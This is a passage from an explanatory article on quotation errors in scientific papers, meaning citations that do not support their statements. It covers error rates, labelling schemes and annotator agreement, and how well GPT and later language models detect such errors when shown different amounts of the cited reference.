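# Detecting citations that do not support their statements: how well large language models do it, and how much of the reference they need to see

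## Citations that do not support their statements, and how a language model checks them

A quotation error occurs when a scientific paper cites a real work for a statement that the work does not support. Despite the name, the paper need not quote the work directly. Citing it for a paraphrased finding or a single number can also be a quotation error. Medical researchers have counted these errors by hand since the 1980s. More recently, others have used large language models for this task. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can assess whether a scientific text supports a given sentence.

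The *statement* is the sentence, or part of a sentence, that carries the citation, and the *reference* is the cited work. A checker judges each statement-reference pair separately. A sentence with four citations yields four pairs, and one reference may not support its statement even when the other three do.

Four real cases from Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, show how different the failures can look. The crudest is an irrelevant reference: a paper on high school translation classes reported a correlation between students' participation and their performance, and cited an article about codon usage and protein structure. An anatomy paper has a wrong number. It gave 65% as the share of cases in which the right renal artery leaves the aorta higher up than the left, where the reference has 53.3%. A geology paper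 described gas pressure fracturing nearly solid magma but dropped a condition, since in the reference the pressure builds up only if the mineral plagioclase is crystallising too. The contradiction concerns singing. Its authors wrote that the hormone oxytocin increases during group singing, and the journal later ran a correction. (The passage that Zhang and Abernethy print from the reference describes a fall in a different hormone, cortisol, so a reader has to take the contradiction on trust.)

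### What a database can catch

Quotation errors are easy to confuse with two other faults. The bibliographic details may be wrong, such as a name, a year or a page number, or the reference may not exist, which is a well-known problem when people write with chatbots. Software can catch both by checking the reference against a catalogue of published work, without examining the statement that cites it.

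Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, searched bibliographic databases and the web for 2.2 million citations from papers at eight AI and computer security conferences. They flagged a citation if its title differed from every title on record by more than about a word or two. They checked 2,530 flagged citations by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid. These appeared in 1.07% of the 56,381 papers, and in 1.61% of the papers from 2025. About one citation in 3,000 was therefore invalid, which they regard as a lower bound.

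*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up each citation in catalogues such as Crossref and OpenAlex and has a language model compare the citation with the catalogue record. On physics citations, some of them deliberately corrupted, the system scored 98.3 out of 100 for invented references and 81.7 for real ones with a wrong detail (on the F1 measure explained below). It does not check whether the cited paper supports the claim. Neither does the benchmark in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which covers only whether the work exists and whether its title, authors, venue, year and identifiers are right. Publishers' own screening tools have the same limit, according to *From existence checking to semantic auditing* (Ansorge, 2026), an opinion paper by a frequent reviewer. A correctly formatted citation of the codon article would pass all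 of these checks.

Clerical errors and quotation errors overlap in one case. If authors scramble the numbering of their reference list, the affected statements cite the wrong papers, and Zhang and Abernethy point out that this shows up as a quotation error.

### How common the errors are, and why reviewers miss them

The best current estimate of the quotation error rate is 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%), from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. Major errors, where the reference does not support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of quotations, and minor errors 7.8%. In the first study of the subject, from 1985, one major error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources with no mention of the syndrome, and one minor error was "42 patients"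 where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes some citations of a review article instead of the original study. A checker that finds the claim in the review would reasonably pass those citations, so a language model should not be expected to flag the full 16.9%.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had reported higher error rates. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) found 25.4% in total and 11.9% major, from 28 studies. The rates differ because of how they were calculated, not because authors became more careful. The 2015 analysis mostly divided the errors by the number of references. The newer one divides them by the number of citations, which is larger because papers cite an average reference about 1.6 times. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the total rate for the 28 older studies in the new way, they got 17.0%.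 They found no trend in error rates across four decades.

The 16.9% figure is still uncertain. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the studies, and those studies averaged 12.7% against 21.5% in the rest, so the true rate may well be higher. Results also vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Every count also depends on human judgement. Where studies measured agreement between their raters, it averaged 0.73 on the kappa scale, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. But the one study in the 2015 analysis that gave separate figures had a kappa of only 0.26 for minor errors, and no checker, human or machine, can score well against labels that experts disagree on.

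Outside medicine, *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) examined 250 random citations from journals of the rank of *Science* and *Nature* and found 25% faulty. The total is higher than in medicine, but in the breakdown reported by Times Higher Education, about half of the faults (12.9% of all citations) were statements that no outside reference could substantiate. For example, some authors claimed to have used another paper's methods but described their own in too little detail for anyone to compare. Another 8.5% of citations were unsubstantiated, close to the medical figure for major errors, and 3.6% had a minor error.

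The harm caused by such citations is less clear. Zhang and Abernethy recall a 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whose hundreds of uncritical citations may have contributed to the opioid crisis in the United States. Baethge and Jergas found little firm evidence on consequences in general and note that a statement with a wrong citation may still be true.

Peer review does not filter these errors out, mainly because reviewers seldom check for them. Of the 30 reviewers who answered the question in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 7 said they check the reference section carefully, 18 skim it and 5 skip it. Those who look at it are mostly checking for missing related work, and whether the references support the text was not among the answers. Ansorge blames the workload, because reviewers are unpaid and have ten days to two weeks to review an article with fifty or more references.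 Checking is also slow. Smith and Cumberledge needed two months for their sample, which included a reference to an old 1,000-page medical textbook, cited without a page number. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 38 of 84 authors also admitted that they sometimes cite a paper from its title or abstract when they cannot get the full text.

### Two sets of labels

Zhang and Abernethy took their labels from earlier citation studies, including Smith and Cumberledge's. A pair is *fully substantiated* if the reference supports the relevant part of the statement. It is *partially substantiated* if the statement contains a minor error that does not defeat its purpose, as with the renal arteries. Otherwise it is *unsubstantiated*, whether the reference contradicts the statement, deals with something unrelated or omits the point.

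Automated fact-checking has its own tradition. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built SciFact, a set of 1,409 scientific claims. Annotators compared the claims with the abstracts of cited papers and chose between "supports", "refutes" and "no information", a label that later datasets usually call "not enough information". The two schemes line up like this:

| What the reference contains | Substantiation label | Fact-checking label |
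|---|---|---|
| Support for the relevant part of the statement | Fully substantiated | Supports |
| Support, apart from a minor error | Partially substantiated | No counterpart |
| The opposite of the statement | Unsubstantiated | Refutes |
| Nothing on the point | Unsubstantiated | Not enough information |

The labels in the last row cause most of the trouble because they can apply to both bad and good citations. The codon article, an indefensible citation, is "unsubstantiated" under one scheme and "not enough information" under the other. In SciFact, a good citation gets the same label if its support is in the results section, because the annotators saw only the abstract. They found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts, but the other 37% were not necessarily bad citations.

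Authors rarely cite a paper that contradicts their own claim, so Wadden and colleagues had an expert create claims for the "Refutes" label by reversing existing ones, for example changing "protects against severe anemia" to "raises vulnerability to severe anemia". A model trained on these claims may become good at spotting reversed findings without getting any better at noticing when a statement leaves out a condition given in the cited paper.

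The label "not enough information" has no settled meaning either. In *SciFact-Open* (2022), a successor to SciFact, it covers every abstract without evidence for or against the claim. The survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023) describes other datasets that use it only for evidence that is inconclusive. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a prototype tool for peer reviewers that uses the label when it cannot reach a confident verdict. The tool's other labels are "supported", "partially supported" and "not supported". To score these four labels against datasets with three, Mocan and colleagues had to merge "partially supported" with one of the others. For the same model verdicts on a set of biomedical citations, accuracy was 72% when "partially supported" counted as "supported" and 32% when it counted as "not enough information".

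### One check, step by step

A citation can cover only part of a sentence, so the first step in checking it is to isolate the statement it is meant to support. In one sentence from the SciFact material, researchers call for work on a signalling pathway in fat tissue and its link to heart disease, "given the major role" that another signal, IL-6, plays in the condition. They cite two papers, but only for the remark about IL-6. Wadden and colleagues rewrote that remark by hand as "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease." Mocan and colleagues instead use a language model, which matches each citation to its own part of the sentence, includes neighbouring sentences that depend on the same source, and works out what pronouns refer to. Their tool also takes account of hedges such as "may indicate", so that a cautious statement needs less support from the source.

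The program must then obtain the reference, and it often can't. Mocan and colleagues got the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The rate was 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing references had no free copy on the web. An audit confirmed that 93% of the downloads were the right paper. For the rest, the program may have checked the statement against a paper that wasn't the one cited.

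The program then splits the text into pieces. Zhang and Abernethy use chunks of 256 tokens (words or fragments of words) that overlap by 20 tokens, so that a sentence at the edge of a chunk is more likely to appear whole in one of them. Mocan and colleagues use overlapping windows of three sentences, or five when the statement is about a cause or a prediction.

A program can use up to three techniques to rank the pieces by their similarity to the statement. An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the program compares the statement's list with that of each piece. *Keyword search* scores a piece by the words it shares with the statement and gives rare words more weight, which helps with exact terms like the name of a gene. In *reranking*, a slower model takes the statement and one piece together and scores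 how well they fit. Because it is slower, it scores only the best candidates from the earlier search. Zhang and Abernethy used embeddings and kept the top three pieces. RefVerifier can use all three techniques, but by default it now skips them and makes a single call to a model, which takes in the whole paper, picks out the relevant passages and produces the verdict.

When a check ranks passages, the model doesn't see those below the cutoff. "Unsubstantiated" then strictly means that the abstract and three excerpts contained no support, though the rest of the paper may contain some.

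Zhang and Abernethy's prompt assigns the model the role of an experienced scientific writer and editor, defines the three labels, and includes the title of the citing article, the statement, and the title, abstract and excerpts of the reference. It has no separate field for the part of the statement that the citation covers, so the model has to work that out from the sentence. The model returns a label and a short explanation.

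A person still has to read the tool's verdict on each citation. In RefVerifier, clicking on the evidence opens the cited paper at the highlighted passage, so the reviewer can quickly see whether they disagree with the tool. Ansorge proposes that the software score each citation so that reviewers can inspect only those below a threshold, but says the reviewer remains responsible for the result either way.

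### Scoring a checker

Suppose a checker goes through 100 pairs, of which 16 contain a quotation error, roughly the rate in medicine. These counts are invented:

| | Flagged as an error | Passed as sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation error | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Sound citation | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, (12 + 76) / 100, or 88%. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the checker flags, 12 out of 16, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of flags that mark real errors, 12 out of 20, or 60%, so an editor who follows up every flag will find no error in two out of five.

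A checker that passed every citation would have an accuracy of 84% here without detecting any errors. Many studies therefore report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is low if either is low. In the table, F1 is 0.67 for the label "error" and 0.93 for the label "sound", which has a precision of 76/80 and a recall of 76/84. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.80, and it counts the rare label as heavily as the common one. A checker that passed every citation would have a macro-F1 of only 0.46, because its F1 for errors would be zero.

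Precision also depends on the share of errors in the test set. If the checker in the table were tested on equal numbers of faulty and sound citations, and still caught 75% of errors and wrongly flagged 8 in every 84 sound pairs, its precision would rise from 60% to about 89%. Test sets often contain a far larger share of errors than real reference lists do. For example, 45% of the 250 pairs that Zhang and Abernethy assembled to test GPT models are unsubstantiated.

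## How three GPT models did when shown more or less of the reference

Zhang and Abernethy ran the first direct test of language models on quotation errors from across the sciences. Their November 2024 preprint covers three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful. Each model judged the same 250 statement-reference pairs four times, seeing a different amount of the reference each time, so a change in a model's score comes from the text it was given.

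### The 250 pairs

Of the 250 pairs, 112 are unsubstantiated, 14 are partially substantiated and 124 are fully substantiated. Biology and medicine account for 85 of the 250 pairs, chemistry and materials science for 57, and physics, the social sciences, earth science, engineering and computer science for the rest.

Zhang and Abernethy mostly collected existing verdicts instead of making their own. They took 163 pairs from seven earlier publications whose authors had checked citations by hand, including Smith and Cumberledge's. Those publications did not always give the exact sentence judged, so Zhang and Abernethy looked for it in each citing article.

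Another 80 pairs come from PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers. To find them, Zhang and Abernethy looked for papers that journals had retracted in 2022 and 2023 over referencing problems and that had received PubPeer comments about bad citations. The paper on translation classes that cited an article about codons is one of these papers. The last seven pairs, including the one about oxytocin and singing, come from corrections that journals printed.

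For a pair to be included, both papers had to be findable online, the reference had to be a journal article, and the statement had to be identifiable without doubt, since a paper can cite one reference for several points. Requiring a journal article excludes all books, including the 1,000-page textbook that Smith and Cumberledge struggled with. The references in this test are therefore easier to process than those in an ordinary reference list.

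### The four conditions

The model received only the reference's title in the first condition, the title and abstract in the second, and the title, abstract and three best-matching excerpts from the body of the paper in the third. The excerpts were 256 tokens each, for a total of at most 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words, so even in the third condition the model received only a small part of a typical article.

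In the fourth condition, the model received the title and the PDF through OpenAI's Assistant, a service that searches attached files by a proprietary method. Zhang and Abernethy controlled how much text the model saw in the other conditions, but in this one OpenAI's software determined it. Eight references had no abstract and six had no PDF, so for those pairs the model received less text than the condition's name suggests.

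The prompt was the same in every run except for the reference text and, in the Assistant runs, an instruction to read the attached PDF. The models worked zero-shot at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes their answers most repeatable. Zhang and Abernethy settled the wording before the experiment began, so they did not tune it to the answers.

They also tried several older models that other groups had trained on SciFact, the set of biomedical claims and abstracts. When given abstracts, these models answered "not enough information" for all 250 pairs. If that answer counted as "unsubstantiated", their accuracy would be 44.8%, even though they had not distinguished good citations from bad ones.

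### The results

Zhang and Abernethy report their results as percentages. The table adds the number of correct verdicts that each percentage stands for.

| Model | What it saw of the reference | Unsubstantiated (112) | Partially substantiated (14) | Fully substantiated (124) | All pairs (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Title | 72 (64.3%) | 2 (14.3%) | 91 (73.4%) | 165 (66.0%) |
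| | Title and abstract | 95 (84.8%) | 8 (57.1%) | 38 (30.6%) | 141 (56.4%) |
| | Title, abstract and excerpts | 89 (79.5%) | 8 (57.1%) | 38 (30.6%) | 135 (54.0%) |
| | Title and PDF (Assistant) | 89 (79.5%) | 2 (14.3%) | 79 (63.7%) | 170 (68.0%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Title | 100 (89.3%) | 2 (14.3%) | 45 (36.3%) | 147 (58.8%) |
| | Title and abstract | 100 (89.3%) | 5 (35.7%) | 49 (39.5%) | 154 (61.6%) |
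| | Title, abstract and excerpts | 94 (83.9%) | 3 (21.4%) | 78 (62.9%) | 175 (70.0%) |
| | Title and PDF (Assistant) | 95 (84.8%) | 5 (35.7%) | 69 (55.6%) | 169 (67.6%) |
| GPT-4o | Title | 101 (90.2%) | 2 (14.3%) | 37 (29.8%) | 140 (56.0%) |
| | Title and abstract | 103 (92.0%) | 4 (28.6%) | 17 (13.7%) | 124 (49.6%) |
| | Title, abstract and excerpts | 97 (86.6%) | 7 (50.0%) | 43 (34.7%) | 147 (58.8%) |
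| | Title and PDF (Assistant) | 94 (83.9%) | 3 (21.4%) | 73 (58.9%) | 170 (68.0%) |

GPT-4 Turbo had the best overall score, 70%, when given excerpts. With 250 pairs, each overall score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so 70% is not clearly better than the 68% that the other two models reached with the Assistant.

In the most informative comparison, GPT-4 Turbo gave 154 correct verdicts when shown abstracts and 175 when shown excerpts. With excerpts, it correctly judged 29 more of the 124 fully substantiated pairs, but six fewer unsubstantiated pairs and two fewer partially substantiated ones. The drop of six could be chance, but the gain of 29 is too large to be chance, however many individual verdicts switched in each direction.

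The extra text mainly reduced false alarms. After seeing more of the paper, the models accepted citations that had looked doubtful from the abstract. But GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both caught slightly fewer unsubstantiated pairs with excerpts or the whole PDF than with the title alone.

When shown abstracts, GPT-4o caught 103 of the 112 unsubstantiated pairs, the best result in the table, but its overall accuracy was the worst, at 49.6%. Labelling every pair "fully substantiated" would have given the same accuracy. GPT-4o correctly labelled only 17 of the 124 fully substantiated pairs, and the other 107 account for most of its 126 mistakes.

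According to Zhang and Abernethy, models that did badly on fully substantiated pairs labelled most of them "partially substantiated", so GPT-4o did not usually reject these citations outright. An abstract rarely contains every detail of the statement that cites the paper, and GPT-4o marked the citation down for the missing details. It judged more of these pairs correctly when it saw only the title, getting 37 right.

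The number of sound citations that GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted fell even more steeply when it had more text, from 91 to 38, but Zhang and Abernethy explain this drop differently. They say that with only a title, the model accepted a citation if the two papers seemed to be in the same field. With more text, it still judged by similarity, and passages not directly relevant to the statement made the papers look less alike. It therefore rejected more citations of every kind, and caught 95 errors instead of 72. With titles alone it scored 66%, higher than either GPT-4 model, because it was lenient and half the citations in the set are sound.

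With the Assistant, the three models got 170, 169 and 170 correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified as many unsubstantiated pairs as it had with excerpts, and twice as many substantiated ones. GPT-4o improved in much the same way, while GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse than with excerpts. The experiment can't separate the effect of the search method from that of the amount of text, because the Assistant changed both.

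### What merging two labels changes

Much of the models' apparent failure is in distinguishing "fully" from "partially" substantiated statements. Zhang and Abernethy had only 14 partial cases and considered them less important in practice, so they also scored the models with the two labels merged. Under this scoring, a model flags a citation only when it answers "unsubstantiated".

After merging, the results are much more consistent, and showing the models more text generally helped. The two GPT-4 models must have improved by calling fewer of the 138 pairs outside the "unsubstantiated" column unsubstantiated. They can't have improved by catching more errors, because merging doesn't change that column, and their numbers there fell slightly as they saw more text.

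Merging the labels matters most for GPT-4o with abstracts. If it labelled most of the 124 sound citations "partially substantiated", the three-label scoring counts at least 63 pairs as wrong that the two-label scoring counts as right. Its number of correct answers would rise from 124 to at least 187, or about 75%, without any change in the labels it gave.

Which scoring is fairer depends on what an editor wants. An editor looking for irrelevant references can ignore the milder label, but one looking for wrong numbers needs it, because the merged scoring counts the anatomy paper with the wrong percentage as a sound citation. Following up every answer below "fully substantiated" would be tedious, though. Using GPT-4o with abstracts, this editor would have to check 107 of the 124 sound citations, compared with 46 using GPT-4 Turbo with excerpts.

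### Where the verdicts went wrong

In one of the mistakes that Zhang and Abernethy print, GPT-4 Turbo had the abstract and excerpts of the reference and answered "partially substantiated", but the human label was "fully substantiated". The statement, from a paper on the geology of Snowball Earth, is that 200 to 300 metres of fine-grained sediment appear in East Greenland, East Svalbard and South China. The citation stands directly after "South China", and the reference is a study of a rock formation there.

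Zhang and Abernethy attribute this to the span of the citation. The model checked whether the reference supported the whole sentence, including Greenland and Svalbard, and they found the same confusion in many other statements with several parts. They are probably right, but there may be another cause here. The model's explanation also listed South China among the places concerned and gave the absence of the sediment's thickness from the reference as a problem. If the thickness figure was in the paper but not in the three excerpts, the search was partly responsible. Isolating the relevant part of the sentence beforehand, as Mocan and colleagues do, would help with Greenland but not with a missing passage.

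In the copper example, a chemistry review says that early studies coupled certain carbon compounds with Grignard reagents (organic compounds of magnesium) "in the presence of transition metal catalysts such as copper". The reference describes such a reaction with palladium, which is also a transition metal. The human label is "fully substantiated", but GPT-4 Turbo was stricter and answered "partially substantiated" because the reference does not mention copper.

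Zhang and Abernethy regard this as typical of both GPT-4 models. Researchers routinely rephrase and generalise what they cite, or add something they know from elsewhere. Other researchers accept these differences, but the models treated them as errors. The objection about copper has some merit, though, because a reader who follows the citation to learn about copper catalysts will find a paper about palladium. A strict human checker might well have objected to the citation too.

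The label's name may have added to the strictness. The prompt defines "partially substantiated" as a minor error in the statement, but in both examples the model's explanation lists things the reference doesn't cover and identifies no error. That fits the everyday meaning of the phrase, which is that the reference supports part of the statement. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving this situation a separate category, "partial evidence". Zhang and Abernethy used a single prompt, so their results can't show how much a clearer name would have reduced the strictness.

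The definitions also don't cover a reference that supports a side remark but contradicts the main claim. "Unsubstantiated" requires that the reference support no part of the statement, and "partially substantiated" requires that the error be minor.

GPT-4 Turbo made the opposite mistake in the nanofluid example. A paper on magnetic fluids states that "nanoliquids" are mixtures of ordinary fluids and "nano-powders" with a "great range of heat transfer". It cites a comparison of solar collectors, some of which were filled with a fluid containing carbon nanotubes. The human label is "unsubstantiated", but GPT-4 Turbo answered "fully substantiated" on the grounds that nanoparticles make the fluid conduct heat better. The model mistook a related topic for support, an error that Zhang and Abernethy otherwise associate with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

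It is hard to be sure that the model was wrong, though, because Zhang and Abernethy don't give the reason for the case's label. If the solar paper does report better heat conduction, some experts would accept the citation as weak support for a vague sentence. Others might object that the citing authors had no good reason to cite a paper on solar collectors there, but that is different from lack of support, and the prompt did not cover it.

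Zhang and Abernethy checked the models' explanations for invented content, a common worry, and found no significant sign of it. The explanations usually summarised the two papers and then compared them, so a human reader could see where a verdict had gone wrong. GPT-4 was too lenient on a larger set of biomedical citations, so these models are not always strict.

### Whether limited context is enough

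Zhang and Abernethy conclude that language models can detect erroneous citations "with limited context and without fine-tuning". This matters because a checker often can't obtain the full text. Their results support that conclusion for references on the wrong subject, but not for recognizing sound citations, where the excerpts made a large difference to both GPT-4 models. The results also provide almost no evidence about small errors of fact.

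From titles alone, GPT-4 Turbo caught 100 of 112 unsubstantiated pairs, but it accepted only 45 of the 124 sound citations as fully substantiated. A title will rarely reveal a wrong percentage or a missing condition, so the model probably caught so many both because most of the errors were visible from the title and because it tended to flag citations whether or not they were sound. High recall is easy to achieve that way, since a program that rejected every citation would have caught all 112.

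The PubPeer pairs are the most likely source of errors detectable from the reference's title alone. They come from papers that journals retracted over their referencing. While collecting them, Zhang and Abernethy noticed that many major errors in one paper seemed to go with citation manipulation, in which authors insert references to raise someone's citation count. Such references may have nothing to do with the text. For example, the title of the codon article is enough to show that it doesn't belong in a paper about translation classes.

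The published results are not broken down by source, so GPT-4 Turbo's recall on errors from more ordinary papers could be well below the 89% it reached overall when shown only titles. All 80 PubPeer pairs are probably unsubstantiated, given how they were found, which would leave only 32 of the 112 unsubstantiated pairs from other sources. If the 100 pairs that GPT-4 Turbo caught included all 80 from PubPeer, it caught only 20 of the other 32, or 63%. The figure could also be higher, and since the dataset is public, anyone could find out by rerunning the test and scoring the sources separately.

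A second problem is that the sound pairs and most of the faulty ones come from different sets of papers, because complaints on PubPeer are unlikely to yield sound citations. The prompt includes the title of the citing article and the full statement, so a model could do fairly well by distrusting papers that are badly written or on odd subjects, whatever the reference contains. There is no evidence that the GPT models did this, but the design can't rule it out.

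The 14 partial cases are too few to draw conclusions from. Each is worth seven percentage points, so GPT-4o's rise from 28.6% to 50.0% with excerpts is a difference of three pairs. The labels for partial cases are also less certain, because raters can disagree often about minor errors. The shortage of partial cases is the most serious gap in the dataset because the full text should matter most for minor errors, such as wrong numbers and missing conditions.

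The near-even balance of good and bad citations affects the overall scores too. In Smith and Cumberledge's random sample, sound citations outnumbered unsubstantiated ones by about nine to one. Applying each model's accuracy by label to the breakdown in Times Higher Education, minus the citations that were impossible to substantiate, changes the ranking:

| Model and condition | Accuracy on the 250 pairs | Accuracy with Smith and Cumberledge's mix |
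|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, title, abstract and excerpts | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, title | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, title and abstract | 50% | 22% |
| A program that passes every citation | 50% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo given only titles now has higher overall accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo given excerpts, and a program that does no checking is more accurate than either. This is not a reason to prefer GPT-3.5 Turbo, which missed more than a third of the unsubstantiated pairs. Overall accuracy, like precision, depends heavily on the mix of citations.

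### Later tests

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, tested other models on the same dataset. They still cite Zhang and Abernethy's paper as a preprint. They merged the labels the other way, counting the 14 partial cases as errors, which gives 126 faulty and 124 valid citations. They trained on most of the pairs and tested on the remaining 50.

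On those 50, the small open model Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 0.81 without training on the task, and the similar GLM4-9B reached 0.72. Flagging every citation would give about 0.65. Wu and colleagues' system, which combines a language model with a trained model of the citation network, reached 0.92. That score is consistent with catching 22 of 24 errors and raising two false alarms, so catching one error more or fewer would change its recall by about four points. Training also makes the mixture of sources a bigger concern, because a system that learns from the citation network might learn to recognise the part of the network around retracted papers.

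*Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. They used 222 citations from Smith and Cumberledge's sample, which overlaps with the 250 pairs but contains none of the PubPeer cases. They removed from each statement whatever belonged to other references, which should prevent the confusion over South China. They tested Chinese models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Without training on the task, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 37 out of 100 with abstracts and 43 with passages retrieved from the full text. For the error label alone, F1 was at most 17 with abstracts and 24 with more text.

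I​t would be tempting to conclude that models fail once the easy cases are gone, but the labels are partly responsible. Huang and colleagues put both "partially substantiated" and "unsubstantiated" under "contradict", and kept their neutral label for citations that are impossible to substantiate. If a reference doesn't mention the point at all, a model that gives the neutral answer is right in the ordinary sense and wrong by this scheme. Their scores therefore understate how many bad citations the models noticed, just as the PubPeer pairs probably inflate the scores in the earlier test. (Their summary of that test also has Zhang and Abernethy cutting each paper into 256 chunks, where the original has chunks of 256 tokens. It is a small quotation error of the kind that 14 examples are too few to study.)

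Newer GPT models have been through similar tests. Mocan and colleagues ran gpt-5.6-terra on five other public datasets and on eight manuscripts they chose themselves. On the manuscripts, the model was still stricter than the annotator, though less so than the older models. For 25 of 118 claims, it answered "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported".

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations with nine categories of error. They made most of the faulty citations by altering correct ones, and they gave each model the relevant passage so that mistakes could not come from a failed search. All the models still had the most trouble with categories that require understanding the passage, such as overstated findings or claims that are only partly supported. Letting the models reason before answering raised macro-F1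 by an average of 13.0 points when they had to choose among all ten labels, but by only 1.4 points when they were scored just on whether they could tell correct citations from faulty ones.

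## Tests on larger corpora of citation errors marked by annotators

Zhang and Abernethy's test set has only 126 faulty citations, many of them probably from retracted papers. A few months earlier, *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a corpus with almost ten times as many errors, taken from ordinary articles. GPT-4 accepted most of the bad citations in this corpus, which looks like the opposite of Zhang and Abernethy's result.

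### 3,063 citations to 100 biomedical papers

Sarol and colleagues built the Citation-Integrity corpus by searching the medical database PubMed for diseases such as diabetes and COVID-19. They chose 100 highly cited papers with free full text and collected citations to them, with a median of 27 per paper. They sampled from articles that cite the same reference several times, since these references probably matter to the citing article. They left out citations whose evidence is in a table, figure or supplement, which they describe as fairly common. The corpus is therefore not a random sample of biomedical citations, but nobody invented or altered the errors in it.

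Annotators saw the citing paragraph and the full text of the reference. They marked the statement and up to five passages of evidence, then picked one of eight labels. If several errors applied, they were told to pick the most serious.

| Label | Meaning | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The statement agrees with a passage in the reference | 1,863 | 60.8% |
| Contradict | The reference has the opposite | 92 | 3.0% |
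| Not substantiate | The reference is on the topic but does not support everything in the statement | 243 | 7.9% |
| Irrelevant | The reference has nothing relevant to the statement | 217 | 7.1% |
| Oversimplify | The statement oversimplifies or overgeneralises the finding | 111 | 3.6% |
| Misquote | A number or percentage is wrong | 38 | 1.2% |
| Indirect | The supporting passage itself cites another paper for the point | 82 | 2.7% |
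| Etiquette | It is unclear what the authors are citing the reference for | 417 | 13.6% |

"Contradict", "not substantiate" and "irrelevant" count as major errors and make up 18.0% of all citations. The four minor errors make up 21.2%. *Towards automatic detection of citation accuracy errors*, a set of slides by the same group (Sarol, Ming and colleagues), shows a contradiction about laboratory mice that carry the human protein ACE2. The citing paper stated that the protein had not been observed in the animals' gut, but the reference reported that it was most abundant in the colon. In a misquotation from the corpus, the citing paper stated that 32% of patients dropped out of care before HIV treatment, but the figure in the cited source is 23%.

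In total, 39.18% of the citations have an error, more than twice the 16.9% that Baethge and Jergas found by pooling earlier studies. Part of the difference comes from "etiquette", a category that Sarol and colleagues added. It often applies when authors cite several papers together, as in "[2–5]", and a reader can't tell what each one is cited for. This is bad practice, but the reference may still support the statement. Without the etiquette and indirect cases, the error rate would be 22.9%.

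### How often the annotators agreed

The annotators were five graduate and undergraduate students in the life sciences. For the first 30 of the 100 references, two or more of them labelled the same citations independently, and Sarol and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

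Two annotators who assigned the eight labels at random, using each as often as it occurs in the finished corpus, would agree on about 40% of citations, mainly because both would so often pick "accurate". Kappa measures how far the annotators' agreement rises above this chance level, as a fraction of the difference between chance and 100%. It rose from 0.18 in the first round of labelling to 0.31 in the second. A kappa of 0.31 corresponds here to agreement on about 59% of citations.

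Annotators' agreement on the choice of evidence sentences rose from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.37. Agreement was high only on the boundaries of the statement, with a kappa of 0.96, because the statement was nearly always just the sentence containing the citation.

Sarol and colleagues give several reasons why the annotators disagreed. A long paper can have many sentences that bear on a statement, so two careful readers may mark different ones. "Oversimplify" and "not substantiate" differ mostly in severity, which is partly subjective. The annotators also did not consistently follow the rule to choose the most serious error, and they were not specialists in the diseases concerned.

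Such low agreement makes a model's accuracy hard to interpret. For their tests, Sarol and colleagues merged the eight labels into three. If kappa were still 0.31 with three labels, two annotators would agree on about 65% of citations. A model as good as a single student annotator might then score only about 65%, and much of its apparent error would be the ordinary disagreement found between annotators.

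That figure is not a strict ceiling, because the kappa describes the annotators' first attempts. Afterwards, pairs of annotators settled their differences on the first 30 references. For the other 70, one person labelled the citations and a second reviewed and corrected them. One annotator then checked the whole corpus for consistency. The final labels are probably better than any student's first attempt, but the second person on those 70 references reviewed existing labels instead of choosing them independently, and no one has measured how reliable the final labels are.

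Annotators can agree on citations more closely than this. In *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three people with backgrounds in information science labelled 1,444 citations from that field. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was about 0.75, both with six categories and after merging them into three. The researchers ran several rounds of pilot labelling and revised their rules for borderline cases after each one. They also had no category like "etiquette", for which annotators must judge whether a citation's purpose is clear. It isn't possible to tell which of these differences mattered most.

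### GPT-4 and a trained model on Citation-Integrity

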